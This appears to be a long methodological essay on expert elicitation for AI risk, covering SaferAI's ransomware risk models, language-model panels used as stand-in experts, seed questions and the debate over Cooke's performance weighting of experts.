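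Paying experts for accuracy creates a problem for employees who hold confidential information. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI bans staff from "using confidential OpenAI information for personal gain, including in prediction markets". If a panel pays its members by their scores, as the institute's does, a question about a company's next model could put an employee of that company in breach of such a rule. A narrow, correct range would also reveal the secret to the analyst. A careful employee would therefore give a wide range and get a lower information score, and the analyst could not tell whether the employee was protecting a secret or didn't know the answer.

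## AI cyber-risk elicitations and the use of substitutes for seed questions

Analysts can also omit seed questions and check their experts another way. Recent studies of AI-enabled cybercrime have done this, even though cybercrime is better documented than most other AI risks. Much of this work comes from SaferAI, an organization that develops methods for managing AI risk. Its researchers ask experts to estimate from benchmark scores how often criminals would succeed and how much damage they would cause.

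### The hardest task a model can solve

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos et al., March 2025) describes a scenario in which a criminal gang uses tailored emails to get into a large American company's network, installs malware, and steals data or demands a ransom. The researchers asked experts only about the chance that the gang succeeds in creating and deploying the malware. Professional forecasters in another study had put that chance at 25% without AI.

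The experts saw five tasks from Cybench, the set of cybersecurity competition problems in AI Digest's survey. The fastest human team had solved the easiest task in 7 minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each task, the experts estimated the gang's chance of success with a language model that could solve that task but nothing harder. They had 15 minutes per task to write down an estimate, discuss it with their group and revise it. They put the chance at 30–35% with the models of the time and at 40–65% with a model that could solve all of Cybench.

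Nine people attended, but two left after the first hour, and the researchers excluded two others who had misunderstood the question. The published answers for the fourth task come from the remaining five. Three in one discussion group said 60%, 55% and 60%, and two in the other group both said 33%. The average is 48%, which none of the five gave as an answer. Weighting the experts by performance could have moved it anywhere from 33% to 60%.

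The groups disagreed about what a benchmark score means. The first thought that a model that solves hard problems would considerably help the many gangs with limited technical skills. The second thought that competition problems are isolated puzzles, while real malware has to cope with many connected difficulties. As with the dispute over AI timelines, seeds about future benchmark scores could not settle this. That would take a seed about how well people with ordinary skills perform the step itself, with and without a model. Murray and colleagues also recommend such trials, writing that "building more CTFs won't help" (a CTF, or capture the flag, is a competition problem like those in Cybench).

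They did not test their experts on questions with known answers. They excluded two people based on conversations after the workshop, which amounted to giving them a weight of zero. They averaged the remaining estimates with equal weights and give no reason for doing so.

### Fifty estimates from each expert

The December 2025 work was much larger. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of different kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model calculates yearly damage as

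damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

The chance of success is itself a product of probabilities, because an attacker must complete every step, such as entering the network and gaining administrator rights.

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one model, which covered ransomware attacks on small companies. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The model had ten quantities to estimate, each at five levels of AI ability, so each expert made 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lay between them. Each expert therefore gave 200 numbers, plus written reasons. The experts then discussed their answers in an online workshop led by superforecasters and went through all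 50 questions again.

Asking experts to choose their own confidence level is meant to reduce overconfidence, but it makes their ranges harder to compare, since one expert may give a 60% range and another a 95% range. Seed questions could still test whether the ranges are calibrated. If an expert's stated confidence averages 80% over twelve seed questions, about nine or ten of the true answers should fall inside the ranges.

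Murray and colleagues combined the experts' answers by simulation. The simulation repeatedly picks an expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's answers, and multiplies the values. Each expert is equally likely to be picked, so all have equal weight. Murray and colleagues take all the values in each run from one expert because someone who gives a high value for one quantity may do the same for others, and mixing experts would lose that connection. They do not explain why they weight the experts equally. The companion paper, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, mentions "simple calibration exercises" to prepare the experts, not to weight them. It also notes that very little data exists on harms traceable to AI, which makes risk models hard to check.

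Equal weights matter more in this model than in the March study. A probability cannot exceed 100%, but an expert's estimate of the number of attackers has no fixed upper limit, and the model multiplies it by other such estimates. If eight experts expect AI to double the damage and one expects it to multiply the damage by 50, the average increase is 7.3-fold, mostly because of one person. In the actual results, a minority of very high values pulled the mean of the human panel's total risk above the middle half of the distribution. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

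### Checking experts against one another, and with planted errors

Murray and colleagues had no seed questions, so they looked at whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of the expert's ranges and the distance of their best guesses from the group's average. An expert scores high if their ranges are narrow when their best guesses are near the average and wide when they are far from it. The nine scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38.

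The researchers say that this does not measure calibration, because the whole group may be far from the truth. It would also penalize an expert who was rightly confident about something the others didn't know. Scoring people on how well they predict the views of others, as the 2022 tournament did, has the same weakness. The size of the numbers may also distort the score. Ranges and disagreements are both wider for a quantity in the hundreds than for one around ten, so if the calculation pools such quantities without rescaling them, even a careless expert will get a positive correlation.

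The methodology paper describes a check that looks more like a seed question. Before asking a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities in a model without AI, Murray and colleagues secretly changed three of them and rewrote the supporting reasons to match. They warned him only that some values might be false.

| Step of the attack | Team's estimate | Planted estimate | Reviewer's response |
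|---|---|---|---|
| Running the attacker's program on the victim's computers | 50% | 85% | "Maybe" 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | "A little high" |
| Collecting files to steal | 90% | 25% | Not a significant obstacle |

The reviewer objected to all three, which shows that he read the material carefully and did not simply accept the team's numbers. The test is a limited substitute for seed questions because its correct answers were the team's own estimates, each with a warning about weak sources, and because it involved only one reviewer, whom the warning had put on guard. Still, it is easy to run, and an analyst could plant errors for a whole panel to find members who accept whatever they are given. Experts do sometimes overlook information they have been given. In the ransomware study, one expert estimated a value with AI at a third of the stated value without it, apparently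 by mistake.

### Language models as stand-in experts

The nine risk models needed thousands of estimates, so the SaferAI team also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. On the ransomware model, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. For the other eight models, the estimates with AI came only from Claude, and one expert reviewed them for implausible values.

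In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) test whether panels of language models deserve trust. In the Delphi method, experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's reasoning, and answer again. In their version, language models play both the experts and the mediator who writes the summary. Nobody can observe the target, so they check whether the panel passes tests that any reliable estimator must pass.

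One test used verifiable proxies, which are quantities that resemble the target and have known true values. These are seed questions, except that the results are used to decide whether to trust the whole panel, not how to weight its members. The panel saw a description of each AI system and the scores of all but one on a cybersecurity benchmark, then estimated the missing score. On three benchmarks, the estimates of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true scores and average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

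The highest correlations can overstate how well the panel distinguished between systems. The benchmark BountyBench scores systems separately on finding, exploiting and repairing software flaws. Every system is much better at repairing flaws than at finding them, so guessing the average score for each kind of work gives a correlation of 0.79. The panel's correlation was 0.95 or more across all the scores, but 0.71 among systems doing the same kind of work.

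When Lorenz and Fritz asked the models for Cybench scores without showing them any other scores, the errors were about three to four times as large, so memory does not explain the results.

The ranges did much worse than the best guesses. They contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating them as calibrated. A risk model needs the ranges as well as the best guesses, because its simulation draws extreme outcomes from the ranges.

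The second test checked whether the panel uses evidence. With the names of the systems and benchmarks hidden, the correlations fell to 0.30, −0.22 and −0.40. A panel that guesses near the average of the remaining scores would be expected to produce negative correlations, because removing a high score lowers that average. With the names restored, the correlations rose to between 0.71 and 0.97. Most of the gain came from the names of the AI systems, so the panel was mainly using its knowledge of which systems are better.

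The last comparison was with human experts. On the March study's question, GPT-5.1 differed by an average of 5 points from the group that expected AI to help criminals a lot, while the two human groups differed by 16.6 points. SaferAI's researchers, however, had found that their Claude-based panel agreed with the more cautious experts. When experts are split, a language model can agree with some of them whichever side it takes.

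### Two models that pass the same tests

Lorenz and Fritz write that none of their tests can deliver final proof, and their data show how much uncertainty remains after the tests. The table lists the two models' benchmark errors alongside their answers about ransomware for the most capable AI in the study. The human figures are the medians of SaferAI's nine experts, and the last row is the product of the two rows above it.

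| | Without AI | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, BountyBench (points) | | 5.7 | 6.1 | |
| Average error, Cybench (points) | | 4.5 | 4.9 | |
| Average error, CyberGym (points) | | 5.6 | 4.9 | |
| Number of attackers | 10 | 27 | 175 | 30 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 310 | 900 | 400 |
| Attempts per year | 2,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 | 12,000 |

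Weighting the two models by their scores on the benchmarks would give them nearly equal weights, but their estimates of the number of attacks differ by a factor of 19. Both models listed similar limits on the growth of crime, such as law enforcement and a shortage of victims worth attacking, but reached very different conclusions about how much growth those limits allow. Predicting a missing benchmark score does not test that judgment.

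The proxy also requires different reasoning from the target. Most missing scores lie between scores the panel can see, so the panel can place a system between a slightly better and a slightly worse one. On CyberGym, the largest error was for a hidden system that was better than every system shown. The target always requires such extrapolation, from present AI to more capable AI and from solving puzzles to committing crimes. The ice-sheet questions produced a similar result. For sea-level rise by 2050 under strong warming, both models gave a median of about 65 millimeters, while the equally weighted human experts gave 120. Neither figure is known to be right, but agreement between two language models is clearly weak evidence.

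The tests are useful for rejecting a bad panel. Simulated experts also make some problems with the questions easy to find. The instructions for one question gave a typical ransom of $550,000 and said that 30% of victims pay. Four of the five simulated experts on each model multiplied the two and started from $165,000, while the human experts had started from the full amount. After Lorenz and Fritz found the cause in the models' reasoning and reworded the question, every starting estimate was within 6% of $550,000. For a few dollars, an analyst could use a panel like this to find ambiguous wording before asking people.

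Five simulated experts with different personas but the same model give little more than one opinion, and their agreement will look like confidence. Before any discussion, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points per question, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After discussion, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4.

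### Seeds for one step of the ransomware model

Jackson and colleagues list validation among the questions they leave open after their 2026 workshop. They also report that experts struggle to give informed judgments without earlier data to calibrate on. An analyst could produce such data for at least one part of the ransomware model. The chance that the attacker's program runs on the victim's computers is a good candidate because the SaferAI team estimated it at 50% without AI, with a range of 20% to 90%, and admitted that its sources were weak.

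With its clients' permission, a security company can measure something close to this by running a harmless program that behaves like ransomware and recording whether their defenses stop it. A seed question could be based on the results.

> At what percentage of the tested companies will the program run for ten minutes on at least one computer before any defense stops it? The security company will test 200 clients with fewer than 250 employees, once each, between 1 February and 31 March 2027. It will use the version of the program it saved on 15 December 2026. Companies that withdraw don't count, and the question is void if fewer than 150 remain.

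With 200 companies and a true rate of 50%, chance alone would move the result by up to about 7 points in either direction, which is small compared with the experts' likely errors.

This seed tests knowledge of today's defenses, but the target also depends on how much AI helps attackers, which is hard to measure from incident records. Jackson and colleagues note that databases of software vulnerabilities usually don't record whether AI played a part, even when another source confirms that it did. They also expect that data on attacks without AI will become harder to get as criminals adopt it, and that researchers may then have to recruit people for trials to measure how much AI helps. An analyst could combine the two kinds of measurement in a set of twelve seeds.

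| Three seeds about | What varies between them | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated attacks on client companies | Antivirus only, automatic monitoring, monitoring by staff | Knowledge of present defenses |
| Recruited testers without AI, in a copy of a company's network | Three different networks | Knowledge of what moderately skilled attackers can do |
| Similar testers with a named AI model | The same three networks | Judgment of how much AI helps |
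| Real cases that a security company investigates | Three industries | Knowledge of how actual attacks go |

If surprises have a correlation of 0.5 within each group and none between groups, the twelve seeds are equivalent to about eight independent ones by Calleo's method. The true number would be lower, because the two groups of testers work on the same networks. Answering the seeds would add about a quarter to the time each expert spends on the 50 estimates. The experts should answer them in the same form as the estimates, with bounds and a stated confidence.

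The third row is the most relevant and the hardest to measure precisely. With 60 testers in each group, chance could move the difference between the groups by about 18 points either way, so a good expert's range would have to be wide. Having each tester attack several networks would make the measurement more precise.

The rule that experts don't answer seed questions about their own employer would matter here, because participants in the March study included staff of Cisco and the UK AI Security Institute, and such organizations run their own tests.

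Good scores on these seeds would justify weighting experts unequally on the steps of an attack but not on the number of attackers. SaferAI's simulation takes all its values from one expert at a time, so the analyst would have to choose between weighting whole experts and weighting only their answers about the steps. With the first option, an expert's skill at judging defenses would affect how much their estimate of the number of attackers counts. With the second, the simulation would no longer keep each expert's answers together. Running the simulation both ways would show whether the choice changes the results.

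### Parameters with no plausible seed

| Quantity in the models | What someone can measure | Usable seed? |
|---|---|---|
| Success at one step, with present AI | Simulated attacks and trials with testers | Yes |
| Ransom and recovery costs | Records of insurers and incident investigators | Yes, if unpublished |
| Attempts per attacker | Attacks that large companies block, usually without knowing who launched them | Only for the total |
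| Number of attackers | Names that gangs give themselves | No |
| Success with AI that does not exist yet | Nothing until it exists | Not yet |
| Espionage by states | Cases that someone discovered | No |

The number of attackers has the worst combination of features, because it has no upper limit, the experts and the language models disagree widely about it, and no one will ever publish the true figure. Criminals don't report their staff numbers, one person may work for several gangs, and a gang may change its name after a police raid.

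Incident counts can only test several estimates in combination. Gangs that steal data often publish the names of victims who refuse to pay, and anyone can count those names. Suppose one expert estimates that 10 attackers make 200 attempts each, 10% of attempts succeed, and 70% of victims refuse to pay. If the gangs name every victim who refuses, that expert expects a count of 140. A second expert who estimates 20 attackers and a 5% success rate, with the other numbers the same, also expects 140. The count can help identify an expert whose estimates multiply to an absurd total, which is useful because the total determines the damage. It can't be used to tell which of these two experts is right about the gangs, and that difference matters if AI mainly attracts new attackers or mainly improves the success rate.

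Murray and colleagues at SaferAI have proposed two checks on the models. The first is to register predictions before trials of how much AI helps attackers, which would make each trial a prospective seed for the whole model. The second is to test one model's prediction that ransomware attacks per attacker will increase substantially once AI can solve all of BountyBench, by enough for companies that track criminals to notice. If no increase came, that would count against the model, but the cause of any increase would be uncertain because AI systems, defenses and criminals' habits all change at once.

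A question about a hypothetical AI model can become a seed question once such a model exists. That may take only months, since the best Cybench score rose to 82% by the end of 2025, while the December paper had treated 55% as the state of the art that autumn. Experts could record now what they expect testers to achieve with a model that solves every Cybench task, and researchers could run the trial when one appears. Questions about espionage can't become seeds in this way, because the most successful operations are never discovered. The known cases are a biased sample of failures and partial successes, so an expert whose estimates matched them perfectly might still be badly wrong about the rest.

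## Which AI experts seed questions would favor, and whether that is legitimate

Even where usable seeds exist, an analyst has to choose among them, and different seeds have favored different people.

| Seed questions | Who did better | What weights from these seeds would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI test results in the 2022 tournament | Domain experts | Favor people who saw more danger from AI |
| Climate technology in the same tournament | Superforecasters | Favor people who saw less danger |
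| All 38 questions that resolved in that tournament | No group clearly | Change little, unless a few people got most of the weight |
| AI Digest's benchmark questions | People with early and late dates for human-level AI tied | Barely move the date |
| Share of beginners who finished the laboratory tasks | Superforecasters | Lower the estimated chance of an outbreak |
| How much AI raised that share | Virologists, roughly | Give virologists some weight back |
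| Models against virologists on a written test | People who expected fast progress | Favor them on other questions too |
| METR's coding trial | Neither economists nor machine-learning specialists | Favor people in either field who doubted AI tools |

The evidence behind each row is thin. The four AI results in the tournament probably reflect one surprise about language models, and the differences between groups in the laboratory trial could be chance. Still, seeds about what a model can do on a test tended to favor people who expected fast progress, while seeds about what people achieve with a model tended to favor doubters. Both kinds bear on the risk from AI, so an analyst could defend using either.

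*Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends inviting people with knowledge of the subject over people trained in probability, although it finds little evidence for most choices of method. Following that recommendation on an AI panel would exclude superforecasters, whose forecasts of the laboratory trial's success rates were the closest in the table.

### Two experts who trade places

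The following example uses invented numbers. Erin, who builds AI models, puts the chance that AI causes a disaster that kills at least a million people by 2050 at 20%. Felix, who studies how technologies spread, puts it at 1%.

One analyst asks Erin and Felix to forecast ten benchmark scores a year ahead. Erin's ranges fit the results as well as Anna's did in the first worked example. Felix expects slow progress, and three of the ten scores are above his 90% ranges. A second analyst asks them about ten social effects of AI, such as how many firms pay for it and how many jobs call centers cut. This time Felix's ranges fit well, and three answers fall below Erin's ranges because she expected AI to change society faster than it did.

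| Seeds | Erin's counts in the four bins | Felix's counts | Erin's calibration score | Felix's calibration score | Erin's weight | Weighted chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten benchmark scores | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0, 3, 4, 3 | 0.83 | 0.061 | 93% | 18.7% |
| Ten social effects | 3, 4, 3, 0 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.061 | 0.83 | 7% | 2.3% |
| All twenty | 4, 8, 7, 1 | 1, 7, 8, 4 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 50% | 10.5% |

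The weights assume that Erin and Felix have equal information scores. The first analyst reports a chance of disaster eight times as high as the second does, although both used the same estimates from Erin and Felix. With a cut-off anywhere between 0.061 and 0.83, only one expert would count, and the answer would be 20% or 1%, depending on which expert that was.

Using all twenty seeds gives the same answer as a plain average, but that result isn't neutral either, because it depends on having ten seeds of each kind. It also depends on which "social" questions are chosen. AI Digest's respondents greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated public concern, so ten seeds about spending on AI might have favored Erin.

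Correcting for correlation between the seeds reduces the swing. If one strong new model raised several benchmark scores at once, the ten benchmark seeds might provide only as much evidence as four independent ones. Felix's score would then be 0.40, his weight 30%, and the weighted chance of disaster 14.4%.

### The case for weighting

Cooke's argument for weighting experts starts from what a group can agree on when its members disagree about the answer. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, distinguish three goals for combining expert judgments. A census represents the spread of opinion in a field. Under American earthquake-hazard guidance that they quote, an outlier on a panel of five might properly get a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5. Political consensus gives each interest group the same number of seats and each seat the same weight. Rational consensus requires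 the group to commit to a method before anyone knows the result.

Cooke sets four conditions for such a method. Accountability means reviewers can see all the data and reproduce the result. Empirical control means the analyst checks the experts' numbers against observations. Neutrality means the method encourages experts to state their true opinions and does not bias the result. Fairness means nobody judges the experts before processing their answers.

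Anyone who withdraws after seeing the result must show that the method broke one of these conditions or that a necessary condition was missing. Such an agreement would be useful for AI, where companies, campaigners and governments may all prefer particular answers. Hanea and Nane know of no further condition that critics have proposed, although some researchers still reject the classical model.

Supporters of weighting also point out that equal weighting is itself a choice, and that whoever selects the panel influences the answer. On a panel of ten with seven people who think like Erin and three who think like Felix, the plain average is 14.3%. With the numbers reversed, it is 6.7%. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues add in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements* that experts can be weighted equally in several ways, and that analysts rarely validate the one they pick. For Erin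 and Felix, the arithmetic mean is 10.5%, the geometric mean 4.5% and the harmonic mean 1.9%.

In *Building on Foundations*, Cooke gives his standard answer to people who doubt that seeds represent the target questions. He asks whether they would give equal weight, on the questions that matter, to an expert who was accurate and informative on the seeds and one who was massively overconfident. If they would, he says, the seeds have failed in their function.

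Felix missed three of ten benchmark scores, but someone who thinks that disasters depend mainly on how governments and companies behave could reasonably give his judgment as much weight as Erin's. By Cooke's test, the benchmark seeds would have failed for that person. The social seeds would likewise fail for someone who thinks that capability decides everything.

The four principles don't settle this disagreement, because both hypothetical analysts could have published all their data, checked the experts against observations, used a proper scoring rule and prejudged nobody. If the panel had agreed to the seeds beforehand, 18.7% and 2.3% would both count as a rational consensus. Whether the weights are legitimate therefore depends on how the analyst chose the seeds.

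### The analyst who picks the seeds picks the winners

Hemming and her co-authors write that the boundaries of a field are often vague, which makes choosing relevant questions "a subjective decision". The problem is worse in AI because many experts have published their views. An analyst who knows that Erin expects fast progress and Felix doesn't can guess which seed questions each will do better on, and may unintentionally choose questions that favor one of them.

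As with the monthly panel, the analyst should fix the seeds, the scoring rule and any cut-off early, ideally before collecting answers. The analyst can publish prospective seeds at once, but publishing retrospective seeds would give experts time to look up the answers, so the analyst can deposit those with a third party instead. Hanea and Nane recommend publishing all the questions afterward, along with the type of each seed. Cooke's principle of accountability also covers the experts' names, but Cooke and Goossens anonymized the data they offer to other researchers, and an AI panel could do the same.

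Fixing the seeds early doesn't help if one person with strong views wrote them all. Instead, people who are worried about AI and people who aren't could each propose half, and a random draw from the combined list would decide which ones count. Hemming and her co-authors recommend that at least two people with knowledge of the field review the questions. Hanea and Nane add that experts who help with the seeds can't also be on the panel. That is a drawback in AI, where the people best able to write fair seeds are often those whose estimates the analyst wants.

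The analyst can also show how much the result depends on each seed. If the first analyst drops one of the three benchmark scores that Felix missed, his calibration score rises from 0.061 to 0.25 and his weight from 7% to 26%. The weighted chance of disaster falls from 18.7% to 15.1%. Showing that one question out of ten can change the result this much would warn readers not to rely on the decimals.

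### Published criticism of the weights

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested the weights on questions the analyst had not used to set them. In each of 14 studies, he removed one seed question at a time, set the experts' weights from the remaining seeds, and used those weights to predict the missing answer. The weighted combination beat equal weights in nine studies, which could easily be chance.

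Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, argued that this test is biased against weighting. Removing a seed raises the weight of the experts who misjudged it, as it did for Felix, and the new weights are then tested on that same seed. Cooke instead split the seeds of 13 studies into halves and used each half to set weights for the other. The weighted combination won 20 of these 26 comparisons. Cooke puts the probability of doing at least that well by chance at 0.0012, but that is the figure for 21 or more wins. The correct figure for 20 or more is 0.0047, which is still small.

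Cooke scores each combination by multiplying its calibration by its information. On calibration alone, the weighted combination won 13 times, lost seven and tied six in his figures, which is weaker evidence that weighting picks people whose ranges are right. Hemming and her co-authors studied 58 experts who forecast conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. They again found that weighting mainly narrowed the combined ranges, and they warn that an improvement can't be guaranteed in advance.

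Some of Cooke's results show how much can depend on the choice of seed questions. In one study, weighting experts by their performance on the second half of the questions produced a combined judgment that scored 0.0001 on the first half, while equal weighting scored 0.11. The experts favored by the second half must have done badly on the first. An analyst who had written only one half could not have seen this.

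Later tests split the seed questions in many more ways. Cooke reports in *Building on Foundations* that performance weighting beat equal weighting on held-out seeds in 72% of studies, or 78% when four-fifths of the seeds were used to set the weights. Adding the most recent studies raised the figure to 84%. When Bolger and Rowe published another critical evaluation, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) replied that they had ignored the public record of such results.

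That record is a good reason to consider weighting, but it doesn't show which seeds an AI analyst should use. In each of these tests, the seeds used to set the weights came from the same list as those used to check them, so both covered similar subjects. The comparable test for AI would set weights using questions about benchmarks and check them using questions about social effects, and Erin and Felix would fail it completely.

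### People tested outside their own subject

Some experts study harms that build up slowly, such as the loss of skilled jobs, declining trust in the news or the concentration of power in a few companies. Seed questions about benchmarks would test these experts on someone else's subject and then reduce their influence on questions about their own. Few seed questions suit them, because slow harms produce few clear facts within a year. Analysts who choose whatever questions resolve quickly will therefore tend to favor experts whose subjects are quick to measure.

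Hanea and Nane advise a balanced mix of seeds when an elicitation covers several disciplines, or a separate panel for each discipline if resources allow. An AI analyst could use benchmark and security seeds to weight answers about cyberattacks, and seeds about hiring and wages to weight answers about jobs. Felix's answers would then get little weight on cyberattacks and a lot on jobs.

Giving experts separate weights for each subject takes many more seeds. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for a survey with up to 35 target questions. Fifteen for each of four subjects makes 60, which would take five hours at five minutes each, before any target questions. Cooke now considers four hours the limit for a one-on-one session and calls even that "gruelling". In practice, experts could answer only the seeds and targets for subjects they know.

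The analyst faces a bigger difficulty in recombining the subjects. Suppose Erin's 20% is the product of an 80% chance that AI becomes able to cause such a disaster and a 25% chance that society then fails to prevent it, while Felix's 1% is the product of 20% and 5% for the same two factors. The benchmark weights give 76% for the first factor and the social weights give 6.4% for the second, for a combined chance of 4.8%.

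Part of that seemingly sensible compromise comes from the order of the arithmetic. Even with equal weights throughout, averaging each factor first gives 50% times 15%, or 7.5%, whereas averaging the final estimates gives 10.5%. SaferAI's researchers noted that mixing experts breaks the link between each person's answers. Granger Morgan, an engineer who has run many elicitations on climate change, says in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* that analysts should definitely not combine experts' distributions before putting them into a non-linear model, and a product of uncertain factors is such a model.

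Separate weights therefore work best for questions the analyst also reports separately. For a single estimate of overall risk, it is safer to keep each expert's chain of reasoning whole and show how the estimate changes under each set of weights.

### Experts with a stake

Employees of AI companies may score well on AI seeds, even on questions whose answers they don't already know, because they understand the technology. Many also have jobs and shares that depend on how the public and governments see the risk. Similarly, a researcher whose funding depends on concern about AI has a reason to emphasize the danger.

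Seed questions don't detect this kind of bias, because they test only answers that someone can check. An expert can answer every seed question honestly and then misstate their view about 2050. Weighting increases the effect of that misstatement. Suppose an expert believes the chance of disaster is 10% but says 2%. On a panel of 20 with equal weights, this lowers the average by 0.4 percentage points. If good seed scores give the expert 60% of the weight, it lowers the average by 4.8 points.

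Experts might also manipulate their answers to the seed questions. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) report in *The effect of the number of seed variables* that critics worry the scoring rule may reward people who adjust their quantiles to gain weight. As with the easy seeds described earlier, an expert whose ranges contain all ten true answers, split evenly around her medians, scores 0.55. If she deliberately put one range far too high and another far too low, her counts could become 1, 4, 4 and 1, and her score would rise to 0.83. Clemen also asked whether the scheme gives experts a reason to report honestly on each variable. In this example it doesn't, because the rule rewards honesty only over a long run of seeds.

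Cooke accepts that gaming is possible in theory but thinks it would be easy to spot. In all the studies he has worked on, he and his colleagues suspected only one expert of letting business interests influence the answers. This is only mildly reassuring for AI, because most of those panels dealt with technical subjects where few members stood to gain much from the result, and because an analyst can't tell that an expert has slanted an answer when nobody knows the correct one.

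Mixing seeds with target questions makes manipulation harder. Hanea and Nane note that experts may recognize retrospective seeds but may not notice prospective ones. An expert who doesn't know which questions count toward the score has a reason to answer all of them honestly. This works for questions about next year, but experts can tell that a question about 2050 won't be scored in time.

The analyst should therefore publish the estimate with and without people who have a declared interest. If leaving out company staff moves the weighted answer from 4% to 5%, their stake hardly matters, but if the answer moves to 15%, readers need to know that the lower figure depends on people whose employers would prefer it. The analyst could also cap any one person's share of the weight, but should set the cap in advance because it overrides the scores.

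### Questions that nobody may be able to predict

The objections so far assume that some experts are better than others at the target question. Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, begins by asking whether any experts on a topic know enough to make informed predictions. People can know a lot about a subject without being able to forecast it. In his slides, Morgan writes that doubts about predictive expertise should grow as a question moves away from well-tested science toward outcomes that depend on individual and social behavior.

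Many questions about AI risk are of that kind. How fast a chip will run next year is close to the scientific end, while whether rival governments would agree to stop a dangerous project is at the other. An estimate of the risk of catastrophe may depend on both. Weighting experts by their answers to seed questions about chips could then make their guesses about governments look like measurements.

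Cooke and Goossens similarly would not ask experts for the speed of light, because physicists have measured it, or for a god's preferences, because there are no experts on them. Expert judgment suits questions in between, where nobody can measure the quantity itself but relevant theories and measurements exist. An example is the toxicity in humans of a substance that researchers have tested on other species. AI researchers disagree about whether the behavior of present systems is evidence about future ones in the way that tests on rats are evidence about people.

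Seed questions can partly test whether predictive expertise exists, since the analyst can compare experts' answers with a trend line or with answers from a sample of the public. But even if the experts do better, that shows skill only at questions like the seeds. Morgan's doubt also applies to weighting experts equally, because if nobody can predict whether governments would cooperate, averaging twenty guesses won't tell us either.

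Morgan generally prefers to show the range of experts' judgments rather than combine them, partly because a combined distribution may represent nobody's view when the experts rely on different models. For example, neither Erin nor Felix believes their average of 10.5%, and a regulator would learn more from seeing 20% and 1% side by side with the reasons for each. For the same reason, Morgan selects experts to cover all the main perspectives in a field, without trying to match how many people hold each one.

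If a safety rule is worth its cost even at a 1% chance of disaster, a regulator can adopt it without settling which experts are right. If the rule is worth its cost only above 5%, the decision depends on how the experts are weighted. The analyst should then say so and give the results for equal weights and for each defensible set of seed questions.

Where no seed question fits, even the method's proponents advise against weighting. Cooke and Goossens write that rational consensus is not a feasible goal in that case and that the analyst should fall back on a census or political consensus. Hanea and Nane suggest equal weights when every expert on a panel is badly calibrated, because these seem to work much better than trying to make the scores usable.

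The analyst should decide whether the seeds fit before seeing any scores, perhaps by putting Cooke's question to a vote. For each target question, panelists would see the proposed seeds and say whether they would give less weight to a colleague who did badly on them. If most people in each camp say yes, the analyst can use the weights for that question. Security experts might well agree that seeds about simulated attacks are a fair test for estimates of ransomware. They would probably not agree on any seeds for the chance that an AI system escapes human control, in which case the analyst should report the separate estimates without weights.
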